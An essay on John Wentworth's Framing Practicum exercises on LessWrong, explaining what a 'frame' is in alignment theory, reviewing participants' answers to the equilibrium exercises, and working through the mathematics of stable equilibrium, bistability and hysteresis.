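# Exercises for generating frames in AI alignment theory

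## What a frame is and why alignment theorists want more of them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to do what its makers intend. Alignment theorists work on it mainly with concepts and mathematics, and several of them believe their field still lacks a good frame, their term for a way of looking at the problem. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, defined the term in 2021. That year he also began the Framing Practicum, a series of written exercises on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's theory appears. The exercises are meant to make researchers better at finding frames, and whether they can do so depends largely on what a frame is and what finding one involves.

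*Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* (Wentworth, 2021) describes a frame as a set of questions to ask, approximations to rely on, judgments about what to attend to and what to ignore, and ways to divide a problem or system into smaller ones. Its main example is information theory, which Claude Shannon developed at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone system. The theory's immediate value was in changing how engineers thought about their work, since practical compression methods for putting more calls through the same wires came later. Engineers had treated speech and its electrical signal as more or less the same thing, with a voltage that rose and fell with the sound. Shannon showed that any kind of message can travel over any kind of channel with as little error as one likes, provided the channel has enough capacity, and that engineers can measure both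 the message and the capacity in bits.

All four parts follow from this. The new questions were how many bits per second a given channel, such as a pair of microwave towers, can carry and how many a phone call contains. The approximation is that a message of *n* bits needs a channel capacity of about *n* bits, regardless of the message or the channel. In terms of rates, a source that produces *H* bits per second can be transmitted reliably over a channel that carries *C* bits per second if *H* is below *C*, but not if *H* is above *C*. Engineers should attend to throughput and delay, and someone designing a satellite link can ignore the peculiarities of human speech. The work then divides between one team that designs the cable and its repeaters and another that designs the encoding.

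To show what happens without such a frame, Wentworth imagines engineers before Shannon planning a long-distance line that suffers from crosstalk, the leaking of one conversation into another. The cable team wants to maximise bandwidth and leave the rest to the encoder. The encoder team wants a cable built to carry as many clean calls as possible, which would make the best cable depend on the encoding. Each team thinks the other's questions are irrelevant. They disagree about whether a clever encoding can get close to the best possible number of calls out of any cable, but neither team can easily see that this factual question divides them.

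### Correct frames and useful frames

Agreement alone would not have helped those engineers. If both teams ignored crosstalk and encoding turned out not to fix it, the company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a useless cable. If they kept disagreeing, they would at least know not to build it. Wentworth therefore distinguishes between a frame being correct and being useful. A frame is correct when its approximations are accurate, what it leaves out is small or irrelevant, and what it emphasizes matters. A correct frame is useful when its questions and the way it divides up the problem help people get the work done.

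The second virtue depends on the first. Theorists who ask a question assume that its subject deserves attention, and those who split a system in two assume they can neglect most interactions between the halves. If those assumptions are false, the questions mislead and the analyses of the halves do not combine into a correct account of the whole. But a correct frame isn't necessarily useful. Suppose experimenters correctly find that a sled's speed depends only on its weight, the slope, and the materials of its underside and the hill. An engineer who has to bring ore down a mountain may then design for speed, because this frame handles speed well, and forget to check whether the sled will hold together.

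Sceptics on the forum doubt that the word "frame" adds anything here. In their view, Shannon discovered some important truths and other people worked out the consequences. This seems fair as an account of why Shannon's frame is correct, since that depends on the truth of his theorems. It is harder to explain the frame's usefulness this way, because the theorems contain nothing about cable teams and encoder teams, and somebody had to notice that they permit that division of labour. The sceptics have a stronger case about examples. Even an admiring reviewer of *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* wanted more cases than the one from Bell Labs, and a single case backed by a mathematical proof is weak evidence about fields where nobody can yet prove much.

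### Three senses of the word

LessWrong's writers used "frame" before Wentworth defined it, and many use it more loosely than he does. The *Frames* index on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists posts going back to September 2019, while LessWrong's own *Frames* page is a stub with no definition. Writers use the word for at least three different metaphors.

"Frame" can mean three things, which a couple arguing about the minimum wage can illustrate. The first is a picture frame, which tells a viewer what kind of picture to expect. The couple have different frames in this sense if she thinks they are working out the best policy and he thinks they are finding out whether they can live together, because they differ over the context and purpose of the conversation. The second is a window frame, which determines what part of a scene someone sees. The couple may agree on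 the purpose, but she looks at whether an additional worker brings in enough to cover his wage, while he looks at friends who cannot cover their bills. The third is a framework, a structure that determines how ideas fit together and what counts as evidence. Both may look at employment and still disagree because she trusts economic theory over any single study, while he trusts the studies.

Wentworth's use of "frame" combines the window and framework senses. A frame in his sense tells you what to attend to and what to ignore, as a window does, and also supplies the approximations and the ways of dividing up a problem that make up a framework. The picture-frame sense plays almost no part. This matters when reading the forum's older posts on frames, because many of them are about how conversations go wrong and have little to do with breaking down a technical problem.

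### A field without a shared frame

Wentworth equates a frame shared by most people in a scientific field with what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. A field without one is preparadigmatic, and Kuhn described the study of light before Newton as such a field. Each writer on optics had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, was fairly free to choose which experiments to explain, and wrote as much to dispute rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn granted that these people were scientists, yet thought "the net result of their activity was something less than science".

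By Wentworth's account, alignment researchers in 2021 disagreed about which questions to ask, which approximations to make and how to break the problem up, so arguments for the framing made up at least as much of a research agenda as technical content did. Working from different frames also makes it hard for researchers to pick projects that complement each other's, and one group's results may be of no use to another.

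People draw different lessons from Kuhn. In *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, Raymond Arnold (2024) asked how to tell whether a line of alignment research is becoming a promising paradigm. One respondent argued that solved problems establish a paradigm, because people with incompatible ideas seldom agree about the nature of a thing but can all see when somebody has made it work. The respondent allowed exceptions, such as the theory of computation, where a new idea cleared up everyone's confusion at once. If this is right, a frame becomes shared only after it has solved problems for the few people who already used it, though exercises might still help those few find it.

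### The diagnosis in "The Plan"

Wentworth gave frames a larger role in *The Plan* (December 2021), his account of how he hoped to solve alignment. Its first step is to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency", agency being whatever makes a system act towards goals. His best explanation of this confusion was that researchers lack the right frames. They do not know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore or how to divide the problem. They can make up answers, but he saw strong arguments that most of the current ones would fail on new kinds of system. Engineers launching a satellite, by contrast, know the subproblems and can be fairly confident that the same ones will come up on the next mission. He added that his explanation probably leaves out some aspects of the confusion.

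One of his examples is the question of whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent, and whether it has a model of its world, a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome, which the agent tries to maximize), or some other kind of goal. The bacterium swims towards food by changing direction less often when the concentration is rising. This can be described as the pursuit of a goal or as a chemical feedback loop, and both descriptions predict the swimming. Nobody can say with confidence which description also applies to other systems, particularly trained neural networks, whose goals, if they have any, people would very much like to know.

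Wentworth applied the same test to other people's work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on the theory of agents, had studied agents that build copies of themselves. MIRI framed this as a problem about proof systems that prove things about their successors, because it wanted an AI whose guarantees still hold after it modifies itself. Wentworth saw the same problem as a baseline model of evolution, which researchers can check against real organisms if they allow small errors in the copies. The two frames lead to different mathematics and different evidence, though the problem is in some sense the same.

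In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth describes a cluster of researchers who, like him, think substantive progress on alignment is unlikely until someone has answered foundational questions, such as what it means for a piece of the world to optimise. The group is small. One catalogue of safety research gives a figure of between one and ten full-time researchers in its entry on *Natural abstractions*, Wentworth's own line of work.

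Other people in the field reject this diagnosis. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that progress in deep learning has come from experiment, often through crude hacks and intuition, and expects progress in alignment to come the same way. On this view, alignment researchers can do without a deep frame, much as the people who built the systems did. A narrower dispute began in August 2025, when Alex Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he could hardly think of an experiment relevant to his research. He thinks the theory of agents has enough data but lacks understanding, so the answers already follow from what people know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. A long reply objected that humans and present AI models can both be studied, that both resemble agents in some respects, and that thought alone can't establish how close the resemblance is. Another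 reader responded with a list of concepts that came largely from thinking, including Turing machines. Even so, it may take an experiment to show where such a concept applies, and the objection seems sound on that point.

Wentworth's own forecast gives a rough check on the diagnosis. In *The Plan*, he expected work on agency and alignment to go from having no paradigm to having a general roadmap and tools in about five years, or at least to have a workable paradigm himself by then. Those five years end in December 2026. Arnold recalls Wentworth saying that the field was "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one, but he admits he may misremember the conversation, which he dates only to some months before his post.

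Wentworth's plan had changed little by the turn of 2025–26, when he published *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). He still wanted to sort out the confusions about agency, and now also about abstraction, the way a mind summarises a complicated system. His model case is a gas. Collisions between molecules magnify every small uncertainty, so that soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help an observer predict the gas. Any observer, human or machine, can therefore ignore the rest. That would be a correct frame with a physical reason behind it, and Wentworth wants something comparable for the concepts inside a neural network. He claims a first mathematical foothold and describes the search for the next as "wide open, very exploratory". Readers who replied were less sure of the foothold. One accused him of leaping from a few examples to a general theory, and another compared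 seeking a formula for good concepts to seeking one for a strong economy. The update does not report the paradigm he had hoped for, which could mean either that the field needs better frames or that it is looking in the wrong place.

### Recognising, generating and choosing

Researchers who lack the right frames could be failing at any of three separate tasks, since a person may be good at one and poor at the others.

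Frame recognition is seeing that a known frame fits a new case, as when an engineer who has learned information theory realises that she can treat a nerve fibre as a noisy channel. Shannon could not have recognised his frame this way, because information theory did not exist until he created it. He was doing frame generation, which means producing candidate frames for a problem, preferably several, including frames that nobody has supplied. The quarrelling cable and encoder teams had a different problem, because they already had two frames and needed to choose between them. To choose, they needed to know whether encoding could overcome crosstalk.

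A control engineer may immediately recognise the bacterium as a feedback loop. Someone else may generate other descriptions, such as a gambler with poor information or a machine that natural selection tuned for an environment that no longer exists. By doing this, neither person learns which description's approximations hold, or which would still hold for a neural network.

The Framing Practicum mostly exercises recognition, since each instalment explains a frame and asks the reader for new examples of it. But Wentworth's main complaint about alignment is that the right frames are missing, and finding them requires generating frames and choosing among them. He has sketched a method for designing frames, and he insists that it takes mathematical or empirical evidence to show that the things a frame ignores are small. The ability to choose frames may turn out to be scarcer than the ability to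 generate them. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) thinks that AI systems can already help people brainstorm ways of making a vague worry about alignment precise, but that judging whether a given version captures the right worry still takes a person. If so, candidate frames will become easy to produce well before anyone has a reliable way to tell the good ones from the bad.

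## How a framing practicum works and what participants did with it

The Framing Practicum has eleven posts, each on one frame from mathematics or a mathematical science. Wentworth calls such a reusable frame a framing tool. In his introduction to *Framing Practicum*, he writes that much of the value he gets from mathematics comes from these tools rather than from detailed calculations or elaborate models. For example, someone who has studied equilibria can use the concept without writing an equation, as long as she knows what to ask when a quantity keeps returning to the same level.

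The idea grew out of daily discussions between Wentworth and Aysajan, another LessWrong user. Wentworth wrote the first five exercises under his forum name, johnswentworth. johnswentworth (2021), in *Framing Practicum*, posted the exercise on dynamic equilibrium on 16 August, after those on stable equilibrium and bistability. Other people then wrote exercises in the same format. The exercises on incentives and selection incentives are probably by Aysajan, and their author gives Wentworth an enormous amount of credit for them. On 14 October DirectedEvolution (2021), in *Framing Practicum*, added one on semistable equilibrium, which kept so much of Wentworth's wording that it still included the hints from the dynamic-equilibrium exercise until Wentworth noticed. The remaining exercises in *Framing Practicum* cover a general factor and dynamic programming.

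### The marble and the bowl

The exercise on stable equilibrium came first and set the pattern for the others. Wentworth begins with a marble in a round bowl. The marble stays at the bottom if it starts there, and if it starts elsewhere or someone pokes it, it rolls around for a while and then settles at the bottom. A stable equilibrium is a state to which a system returns from different starting points and after disturbances, as long as nothing pushes it too far.

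He then gives two signs that a system is probably in a stable equilibrium. Either it returns to normal after being disturbed, or it stays suspiciously constant over the long run despite plenty of short-run noise. The second sign is useful for systems too large or remote to disturb, such as a city.

Wentworth then explains which questions to ask. Since the marble always rolls back, anyone interested in its long-run position can ignore small pushes and focus on what would change the equilibrium itself. Tilting or bending the bowl would do it, as would giving the marble a static charge and holding another charged object nearby. A very hard push could also knock the marble out of the bowl. Wentworth intends this for someone who wants to change a system's long-run behaviour or find out why it has changed. In either case, that person lists the things that could move the equilibrium and ignores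 everything else.

For the challenge, the reader must think of three examples of stable equilibrium that do not resemble any they have seen before. The examples need not be good or useful, but an answer with fewer than three does not count. Wentworth suggests naming the equilibrium and a few pokes from which the system would recover, so that others can follow the example. For readers who get stuck, he repeats the two signs as hints to look for systems that recover from a poke and systems that stay the same despite noise.

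In the bonus exercise that follows, the reader imagines wanting to change the equilibrium in each of the three examples, or to explain a change in it, and writes down which factors deserve attention and which she can safely ignore. Wentworth expected the whole thing to take 15 to 30 minutes at most.

### Triggers and actions

Wentworth explains this design by comparing a framing tool to a trigger-action pattern, a habit-building technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, has long taught at its workshops. Psychologists study much the same thing under the name of implementation intentions. A person picks a specific cue and ties a specific action to it, such as hanging up her keys when she comes in the front door. After enough repetitions, the door alone brings the action to mind.

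With a framing tool, the trigger is noticing that a situation has a certain pattern, and the action is asking the questions and making the approximations that go with it. The challenge is meant to train the trigger, and the bonus exercise the action. Wentworth thinks noticing is the hard part, which seems right. The comparison with habits is weakest here, because a habit's trigger, such as a front door, is easy to notice. "A quantity that returns to the same level" may describe a marble, a bank balance or a marriage, which look nothing alike.

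This is why he insists on new examples. A reader who reviews only the examples she learned from may associate the idea with marbles, or with supply and demand, and never think of it anywhere else. Looking for examples in unfamiliar places is supposed to help her stop tying the pattern to the settings where she learned it.

But participants in the exercise start with a frame and look for a case, while a researcher starts with a case, usually a confusing one, and has to think of the frame. Wentworth hopes the exercise will make people better at finding frames, particularly for problems whose best framing nobody knows yet, but the exercise doesn't test whether it does.

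### Why wrong answers are welcome

Wentworth adapted his rules from the Babble Challenges, an earlier set of exercises on LessWrong. In the first, listed in the site's *Exercises / Problem-Sets* index, Bird Concept asked readers on 1 October 2020 for fifty ways to send something to the moon. The name comes from the distinction between babble and prune that the LessWrong writer alkjash drew in early 2018. An infant learns to talk by making many sounds almost at random and then dropping those its language does not use. Alkjash thought that people come up with ideas in a similar way, by producing candidates and discarding the bad ones, and that many adults run out of candidates because they discard too harshly.

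The practicum's rules are meant to encourage babbling. Posting wrong answers in public is frightening, but Wentworth allows it because he thinks it is a very fast way to learn. He promised to upvote every complete answer by default, even if parts of it were wrong. He asked commenters to build on promising ideas instead of tearing down weak ones, as in improv's "Yes, and", and he reserved the right to delete unkind comments, even valuable ones. He reasoned that a participant who tries something hard and gets a cold reception learns not to leave her comfort zone again. Participants were also asked to hide their answers behind spoiler tags, which cover text until the reader chooses to see it, so that nobody would copy by accident.

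A promise of this kind is useful only if participants trust it. One participant in the Babble Challenges felt that effort went unseen and that it was unclear which norms really counted. Another forum regular found the challenges needlessly whimsical and wanted exercises that taught another skill besides babbling. The practicum does better on both counts, because its rules are plain and a participant who babbles equilibria at least learns something about equilibria. It gives much less help with pruning, and this shows in the answers.

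### One untidy flat

Richard Korzekwa's answer to the first exercise shows how the two steps are supposed to fit together. One of his three examples was the messiness of his apartment. Sometimes he works hard to get it very clean, and sometimes it gets very messy, but it tends to return to a fairly steady level of slight disorder. This is the trigger step, and both of Wentworth's signs are present, since the apartment recovers from disturbances in either direction and stays much the same from month to month.

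For the bonus exercise he had to work out what holds the level where it is. His guess was that the flat settles where the perceived effort of a little more cleaning equals the perceived benefit of a slightly tidier room, less the nuisance of having put things away where he can't find them. Write *t* for tidiness, *e* for the effort of one more unit of it, *b* for the benefit and *h* for the nuisance. The equilibrium is then the value of *t* at which

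*e*(*t*) = *b*(*t*) − *h*(*t*).

He cleans when the flat is messier than this, but when it is tidier, cleaning isn't worth the trouble and things pile up again.

The equation gives Korzekwa two places to intervene. He could try to change how he perceives the costs and benefits, though he did not know how. Or he could make it easier to put things away and find them again, and he thought better organisation would do both. Better storage lowers both *e* and *h*, so the balance moves towards a tidier flat. A weekend of intensive cleaning changes *t* but not the three curves, so its effect will not last. Korzekwa did not make this last point, but the bonus exercise asks participants to ignore this sort of change.

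People can think of buying shelves without the equilibrium frame, but the frame also predicts that shelves will have a lasting effect, while a weekend of tidying will not. Korzekwa had also noticed that his usual level of mess had been falling as he got older, which raises the question of which of the three curves had moved. Wentworth replied that each of Korzekwa's answers to the bonus exercise sounded like an interesting model. Korzekwa did not report whether he tested any of them.

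### Twenty-two answers

The exercise on stable equilibrium received 22 answers from 21 people, with about 75 examples in total. The exercise required three examples. A participant called Pattern gave seven, and Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who had tried the exercise a few days earlier at Wentworth's request, gave six. DirectedEvolution answered twice, and one of those answers had only one example, about why humans have as many immune-system genes of a certain type as they do.

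By a rough sort, around twenty of these examples concern the participant's own habits, body or home, such as open browser tabs, body weight and the free space on a whiteboard. About as many concern society and the economy. For instance, Oliver Habryka, who posts as habryka, offered the number of houses on fire in a city, which stays near zero because firefighters respond whenever it rises. Another twenty or so involve inanimate objects and physical processes, such as a pond, a rubber band and boiling water. Nine come from biology and seven from computing or mathematics.

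Only one of them concerns AI. Ulisse Mini took an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, and pointed out that adding a little random noise to a picture of a cat leaves the label unchanged, while adding a lot changes it. For pictures that the classifier gets wrong, he suggested searching for the smallest alteration that corrects the label, collecting many of these alterations, and looking for patterns that would reveal a systematic error. He added that this would require a definition of "smallest" that is meaningful for vision. It's a sensible research idea, but it fits the frame loosely, because the label stays the same while the picture itself doesn't return to its clean state.

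The exercise on bistability, when a system has two stable states, produced another example relevant to alignment. A participant expected humanity either to die out or more or less to reach utopia. After a certain point, the participant thought, it would be almost impossible to move from one course to the other, because powerful optimisers would be keeping the world on its course. In this case, the frame adds little to what the participant already believed.

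Few of the participants' examples were about AI, so the answers contain hardly any practice on the kind of problem for which alignment theorists want frames. It would be unfair to blame the exercise for this, because Wentworth never asked for examples from AI, and his rule about novelty pushes people away from the subjects they know best.

Participants also practiced the action step much less than the trigger step. Four wrote out the bonus exercise under its own heading, and several others worked parts of it into their examples. Luk27182, for instance, suggested that three equilibria in his own life each depend on his self-image, so a burst of effort changes nothing, but a series of small steps might change the self-image and with it the equilibrium. Most people who did some of the bonus exercise listed only the things that could move an equilibrium. An anonymous participant and Elliot Callender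 were nearly alone in also saying what they could ignore. The anonymous participant, whose example was the amount of light that reaches a forest floor, dismissed a human trampling a few plants, and also an insect that eats only one of several tree species, because the other trees would fill the gap. Deciding what to ignore is harder than listing causes, because ignoring the wrong thing makes the approximation fail, while listing an extra cause only takes some time.

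### Remembering examples and finding them

Brummli found it harder than expected not to reuse known examples, and had to stay away from physics and markets entirely to feel that the examples were discovered rather than remembered. Wentworth was pleased to hear this, and considered it a strength of the exercise that it gets harder for people who have already used the concept a lot in particular fields.

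Only the participant can tell whether an example is new to her, and she may be mistaken, since people often take a half-forgotten example for a fresh one. Some answers do seem to come readily to many people. When Milli | Martin suggested hair length, Wentworth remarked that a surprising number of people independently come up with hair or beard length, including people who had done the exercise with him in person. He wondered whether it was the most natural example. Another participant, Cedar, doubted it, and considered falling objects or temperatures evening out to be the natural examples. Cedar thought hair belonged to a second box, where people go when told to think outside the box, and wanted to know which other answers kept recurring.

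The most common answer on the page itself is the amount of time a person spends with other people. Four of the 21 participants gave it, with nearly the same explanation: too little company makes them lonely or bored, too much wears them out, and they correct in the other direction. Three chose clutter on a surface or in a room, and two chose where they park their car. Spoiler tags were meant to keep the answers independent, but at least two people could not get them to work, so some participants may have seen other answers before writing their own. The exercise only asks participants to find something new to them, so the four who gave the same example may all have done that. But the overlap suggests that participants often stop at the first familiar thing that fits, usually something from their everyday lives.

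DirectedEvolution gave the most informative account of how the search goes. At first, DirectedEvolution would pick a theme, with all its details, and try to argue that it was a stable equilibrium. One attempt used hunger, starting with a person eating a full plate of food. But she might leave some, wash the plate and fill it again the next day, so it was no longer clear what was stable. The exercise became much easier once DirectedEvolution realised that the person doing it decides what is inside the system and what is outside. If the system excludes cooking and digestion and includes only the food that already exists, lunch settles into a state with empty plates and full stomachs.

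Where to draw the boundary depends on the purpose. Someone who runs a restaurant wants a constant stock of food, so they should count deliveries as part of the system. Someone packing for a picnic wants no food left to carry home, so the simple version is enough. DirectedEvolution concluded that it is better to start with the simplest model that has the property of interest, and add details as needed, than with the most complicated model one can handle.

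Wentworth thought this insight especially important for systems in which several processes settle at different speeds. A commodity's price, for example, has a short-term equilibrium, which balances current supply and demand, and a long-term one, which businesses bring about by opening and closing in response to the price. An economist studying the short term treats the opening and closing of businesses as outside the system. The participant had therefore rediscovered a standard move in economic modelling while working through a difficulty with the lunch example, which is about the best evidence in the thread that the exercise can teach something. But because participants can often redraw the boundary until the frame fits, a fit is easier to achieve and less impressive.

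### Mistakes

Habryka's second example was a very heavy rock, whose weight tends not to change. He then noticed that the rock returns to its old weight after being caked in mud, because the mud dries and falls off, but not after losing a piece, because the piece does not grow back. He looked for an example that recovers from both kinds of change and chose a car, which gets heavier with dirt and lighter with wear, and which its owner keeps near the same weight by maintaining it. Wentworth had hoped wrong answers would clarify the definition, and the rock helped Habryka see that the system has to return after a change in either direction.

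Two participants reached opposite conclusions about planetary orbits. Towards_Keeperhood gave the planets as an example because a planet still moves in an ellipse around the sun after a small disturbance. Intrepidadventurer had the same idea but withdrew it because a push changes an orbit permanently. Intrepidadventurer is right if the state in question is a particular orbit, but Towards_Keeperhood could be right if it is just being in orbit. Nobody on the thread compared the two answers or asked which state was meant.

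LessWrong's exercise index is for problems that have solutions or at least a clear feedback loop. The practicum has no solutions, so any feedback has to come from other participants and from Wentworth, who usually picked out the examples he liked, in keeping with his rules. As a result, an answer could be wrong without anyone telling its author.

The exercise on dynamic equilibrium, where the parts of a system keep changing while their overall distribution stays the same, led to a longer exchange. DirectedEvolution had given the body's constant replacement of its cells as an example, noting that blood cells and gut cells make up 96% of the turnover. Wentworth guessed that blood cells dominate because there are so many of them. DirectedEvolution answered that red blood cells number only about 30 billion, a little under 0.1% of all the cells in the body. That puzzled Wentworth, because skin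 cells turn over at least as fast and should be at least as numerous. DirectedEvolution went back to the research literature, which gives a total turnover of about 330 billion cells a day, 65% of them red blood cells, and found a unit error. The body has almost 3 trillion red blood cells, about 8% of its total. Wentworth replied that he felt much less confused.

Under the rule about posting wrong things, a public mistake and a puzzled question led to a correction within a few comments, but the corrected figure is also wrong. Wentworth points out that in a dynamic equilibrium, parts must leave a state at the same rate as they enter it. If the body makes *r* cells a day and each lives for *L* days, it must therefore contain about *r* × *L* of them. The body makes roughly 215 billion red cells a day (65 per cent of 330 billion), and each lives for about 120 days, so it should contain about 26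 trillion. That agrees with published estimates and is more than eight times the number the two of them settled on. It would also have cleared up Wentworth's puzzle, since it makes red cells by far the most numerous cells in the body.

Both participants knew the frame well, and one of them had written the exercise. They had recognised a dynamic equilibrium and were discussing rates and numbers, but neither did the one multiplication that the frame recommends. A single lapse in a comment thread proves little about anybody's ability, but it illustrates that people can recognise a pattern without taking the action that is supposed to follow, even when they have just been practising.

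Other participants got more out of the action step. In the exercise on bistability, one of them used the broken-windows theory of crime, which says that visible disorder attracts more disorder. If the theory is right, neighbourhoods should cluster at low or high levels of crime with few in between, which someone could check. A believer should say beforehand whether to expect the clusters among cities, neighbourhoods or single blocks. Another participant gave what was perhaps not a very good example, that it is either snowing or not snowing, with little in between. A commenter agreed but realised that he had no idea what mechanism would cause this, which led him to ask a good question about why clouds come in separate lumps instead of spreading evenly across the sky.

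### Reusing old equilibria

Wentworth changed the format for the exercise on timescale separation. Under this frame, one can treat a process as constant if it is much slower than whatever one cares about, and as already settled if it is much faster. Participants were to take three equilibria from the previous three exercises, rather than find new systems, and describe for each a use with a timescale short or long enough for one of these approximations to hold. The expected time fell to 15 minutes at most. There was no separate bonus exercise, because the main challenge now covered the action step, which is deciding which approximations to try after recognising an equilibrium.

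Participants had no trouble with the exercise. One returned to the example of a pond, where a stone makes ripples but anyone who follows the water level over days and weeks can treat the surface as always flat. Another, who had earlier mentioned the amount of muscle on a human body, noted that people lose muscle as they age, but so slowly that someone working out lean and fat mass today can ignore the loss. As a commenter observed, most people would reach these conclusions by common sense anyway, and the frame supplies a formal reason for them. That may be enough for an exercise, since learners have to start with cases where they can tell whether the approximation is any good.

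After giving his three examples, Adam Shimi added two earlier equilibria to which he thought the frame did not apply, which the instructions did not require. He called these almost as important. The first was a chess move, in which a hand carries the piece through the air along some complicated path and the piece ends up on one square or another. This had been a popular example of bistability, and one commenter said that a piece left on the edge of a square made him want to push it properly in. But the neat result comes from ignoring small differences in where the piece stands, not from one process being faster than another. The second was jazz improvisation over a fixed series of chords. The notes keep changing while the harmony remains the same, but the harmony is an abstract property of the music that includes movement, not the result of a process that runs much faster or slower than the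 listener's attention.

A reply praised the idea of listing cases that look right but are not. It is a good idea, because a cue that goes off in every situation is useless, so a participant who trains the trigger step should also learn when the cue should not go off. Wentworth's standard instructions don't include this. Under them, participants list cases that fit and get an upvote for three, and other people are discouraged from pointing out that a case doesn't fit. Adding a fourth item, a case that looks right but is not, would take a participant a few minutes. Another participant, Thoroughly Typed, did the exercise on dynamic equilibrium and decided, unprompted, that two examples from the first exercise, browser tabs and social contact, belonged under the new heading. That requires telling two similar frames apart, which is a better sign of learning than three more examples of either.

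### Who took part

After the first exercise, participation fell. The one on dynamic equilibrium drew six answers, the last of them from June 2024, and the one on turnover time drew four. Comments and karma, the forum's score from readers' votes, give a rougher picture of some of the others:

| Exercise | Comments | Karma |
|---|---|---|
| Bistability | 19 | 37 |
| Dynamic equilibrium | 17 | 24 |
| Timescale separation | 10 | 32 |
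| Comparative advantage | 7 | 13 |
| Semistable equilibrium | 18 | 26 |
| General factor | 9 | 22 |

By comparison, the first Babble Challenge drew 114 comments. Comment counts also overstate the amount of practice. Half of the 18 comments on semistable equilibrium are from a conversation between DirectedEvolution and a newcomer called Nemoto, which turned to bacterial growth and how voting works. Apart from DirectedEvolution, only three people posted a set of examples. The exercises also drew largely the same people. At least four of the six who answered the exercise on dynamic equilibrium also answered the one on stable equilibrium.

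The decline has several possible explanations. Wentworth warned that the bonus exercise on dynamic equilibrium was more abstract and trickier than the earlier ones. The novelty may also have worn off, or regular readers may have done later exercises privately without posting. The numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they leave out readers who tried the first exercise, failed to think of three examples and closed the page. Because everyone on the thread did well enough to be willing to post, it is impossible to work out from their answers how hard the exercise is or what share of people can do it.

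The answers also don't show whether anyone improved. No participant took a test before and after, there was no comparison group, and the people who found examples quickly may already have been good at it. Several participants wrote easily about entropy, error-correcting codes or immunology, and DirectedEvolution was a graduate student in biomedical engineering.

Wentworth eventually paid DirectedEvolution $40 for a new exercise on semistable equilibrium, a point that attracts a system from one side and repels it on the other. He said he would probably reward later posts that met his standards. He found the frame bizarre and counted that in its favour, since he had never thought about anything quite like it. But he doubted that such equilibria occur in practice, because the slightest change in a system's parameters leaves it with either two equilibria or none. DirectedEvolution replied that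 a system may still spend a long time near the point if it approaches slowly and is rarely disturbed.

Despite his doubts, Wentworth did the exercise and produced three examples: a bullet either punctures armour or stops, a student either gives up a subject or gets far enough to enjoy it, and a business either runs out of patient investors or reaches profitability and grows. DirectedEvolution liked all three, but remarked that they resemble a ball rolling uphill, which continues down the far side if it has enough speed to pass the top. A semistable equilibrium requires the ball to slow to a reliable stop at the top, which such a ball does not do. The examples therefore belonged to a different frame, though Wentworth thought the ideas were worth paying for.

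## The eleven frames in the series and the questions each one raises

Four of the eleven frames describe systems that settle, two concern how fast things change, and four deal with choice or selection. The remaining frame, the general factor, is about many effects that share a cause. The exercises explain the frames mostly in words, with a little arithmetic about fruit and road distances. Nearly all of the frames have simple standard equations. The posts mostly leave these out, but they are often the quickest way to see where a frame stops working.

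### Stable equilibrium and bistability

With a stable equilibrium, the rule is to ignore pushes and ask what would move the resting point. In the simplest model, the system returns at a speed proportional to its distance from rest:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* − *E*).

Here *x* is the state, *E* is the resting value and *k* is how strongly the system corrects itself. A system that starts at *x*₀ is at *E* + (*x*₀ − *E*)e^(−*kt*) after time *t*. The starting point appears only in a term that shrinks towards zero, so pushing the state has no lasting effect, but changing *E* does.

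This reasoning fails if *E* moves too fast. If *E* rises at a steady rate *v*, the state ends up a constant *v*/*k* behind it. *Equilibrium reasoning* (2008), a post about social systems, compares such cases to a marble on a rotating dinner plate, which keeps rolling. According to the post, coarse feedback can also keep a system from settling. Suppose producers can respond to the market only once a year, and each time they correct by 2.2 times the gap. A surplus of 10 becomes a shortage of 12 and then a surplus of 14.4, so the swings grow even though an equilibrium exists.

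Bistability should come to mind when something that can vary continuously keeps ending up in one of two conditions. Wentworth's favourite example is the buffer in a digital circuit, which turns roughly 1 volt into 0.01 and roughly 4 volts into 4.99. Without buffers, a 5-volt signal would sag to 4 and then to 3 as it passed through successive gates, until nobody could tell a one from a zero. He pictures a marble in a double bowl with a hump in the middle. The question is how hard a kick it takes to get the marble over the hump, and smaller kicks can be ignored. A memory element with a high hump is harder to write to, but it also holds its bit longer because random noise is seldom strong enough to flip it.

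The standard equation for this is

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *h*,

where *h* is a steady outside force. When *h* is zero, the system can rest at −1 or at +1, and the top of the hump is at 0. For other values of *h*, the resting points are the solutions of *x*³ − *x* = *h*. The curve *x*³ − *x* has a local peak of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at *x* = −0.577. Once *h* exceeds 0.385, the left-hand resting point no longer exists and the system has to move to the right-hand one, near 1.155. If *h* then returns to zero, the system stays on the right and settles at +1. Bringing it back would take a force below −0.385. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov (2007), in *Cusp bifurcation*, describe the general pattern, in which a system has up to three equilibria that collide and disappear in pairs as two parameters vary.

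The second parameter sets the height of the hump. *Bifurcations*, a chapter of physics lecture notes, writes the equation as d*x*/d*t* = *h* + *rx* − *x*³, for which the critical force is 2/(3√3) times *r*^(3/2). *Imperfect Bifurcations and Catastrophes*, from a university course, follows such a system with *h* fixed at 1 while *r* falls from 3. The resting state drifts from about −1.5 to about −0.9, then vanishes a little below *r* = 2, and the system jumps to about 1.6. Raising *r* again does not reverse the jump, because the upper resting state exists at every value of *r*. Someone who saw only the drift would think the system had a stable equilibrium that was moving gradually.

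A numerical example shows how much the choice between these two frames matters. A stable system with *k* = 2 and *E* = −1 is almost indistinguishable near −1 from a bistable system with *h* = 0 resting at −1, because both correct small disturbances at the same rate. We can compare them further by giving each the same push to the right and checking their states three time units later.

| Push | Stable system | Bistable system |
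|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.999 | −0.996 |
| 1.2 | −0.997 | +0.972 |

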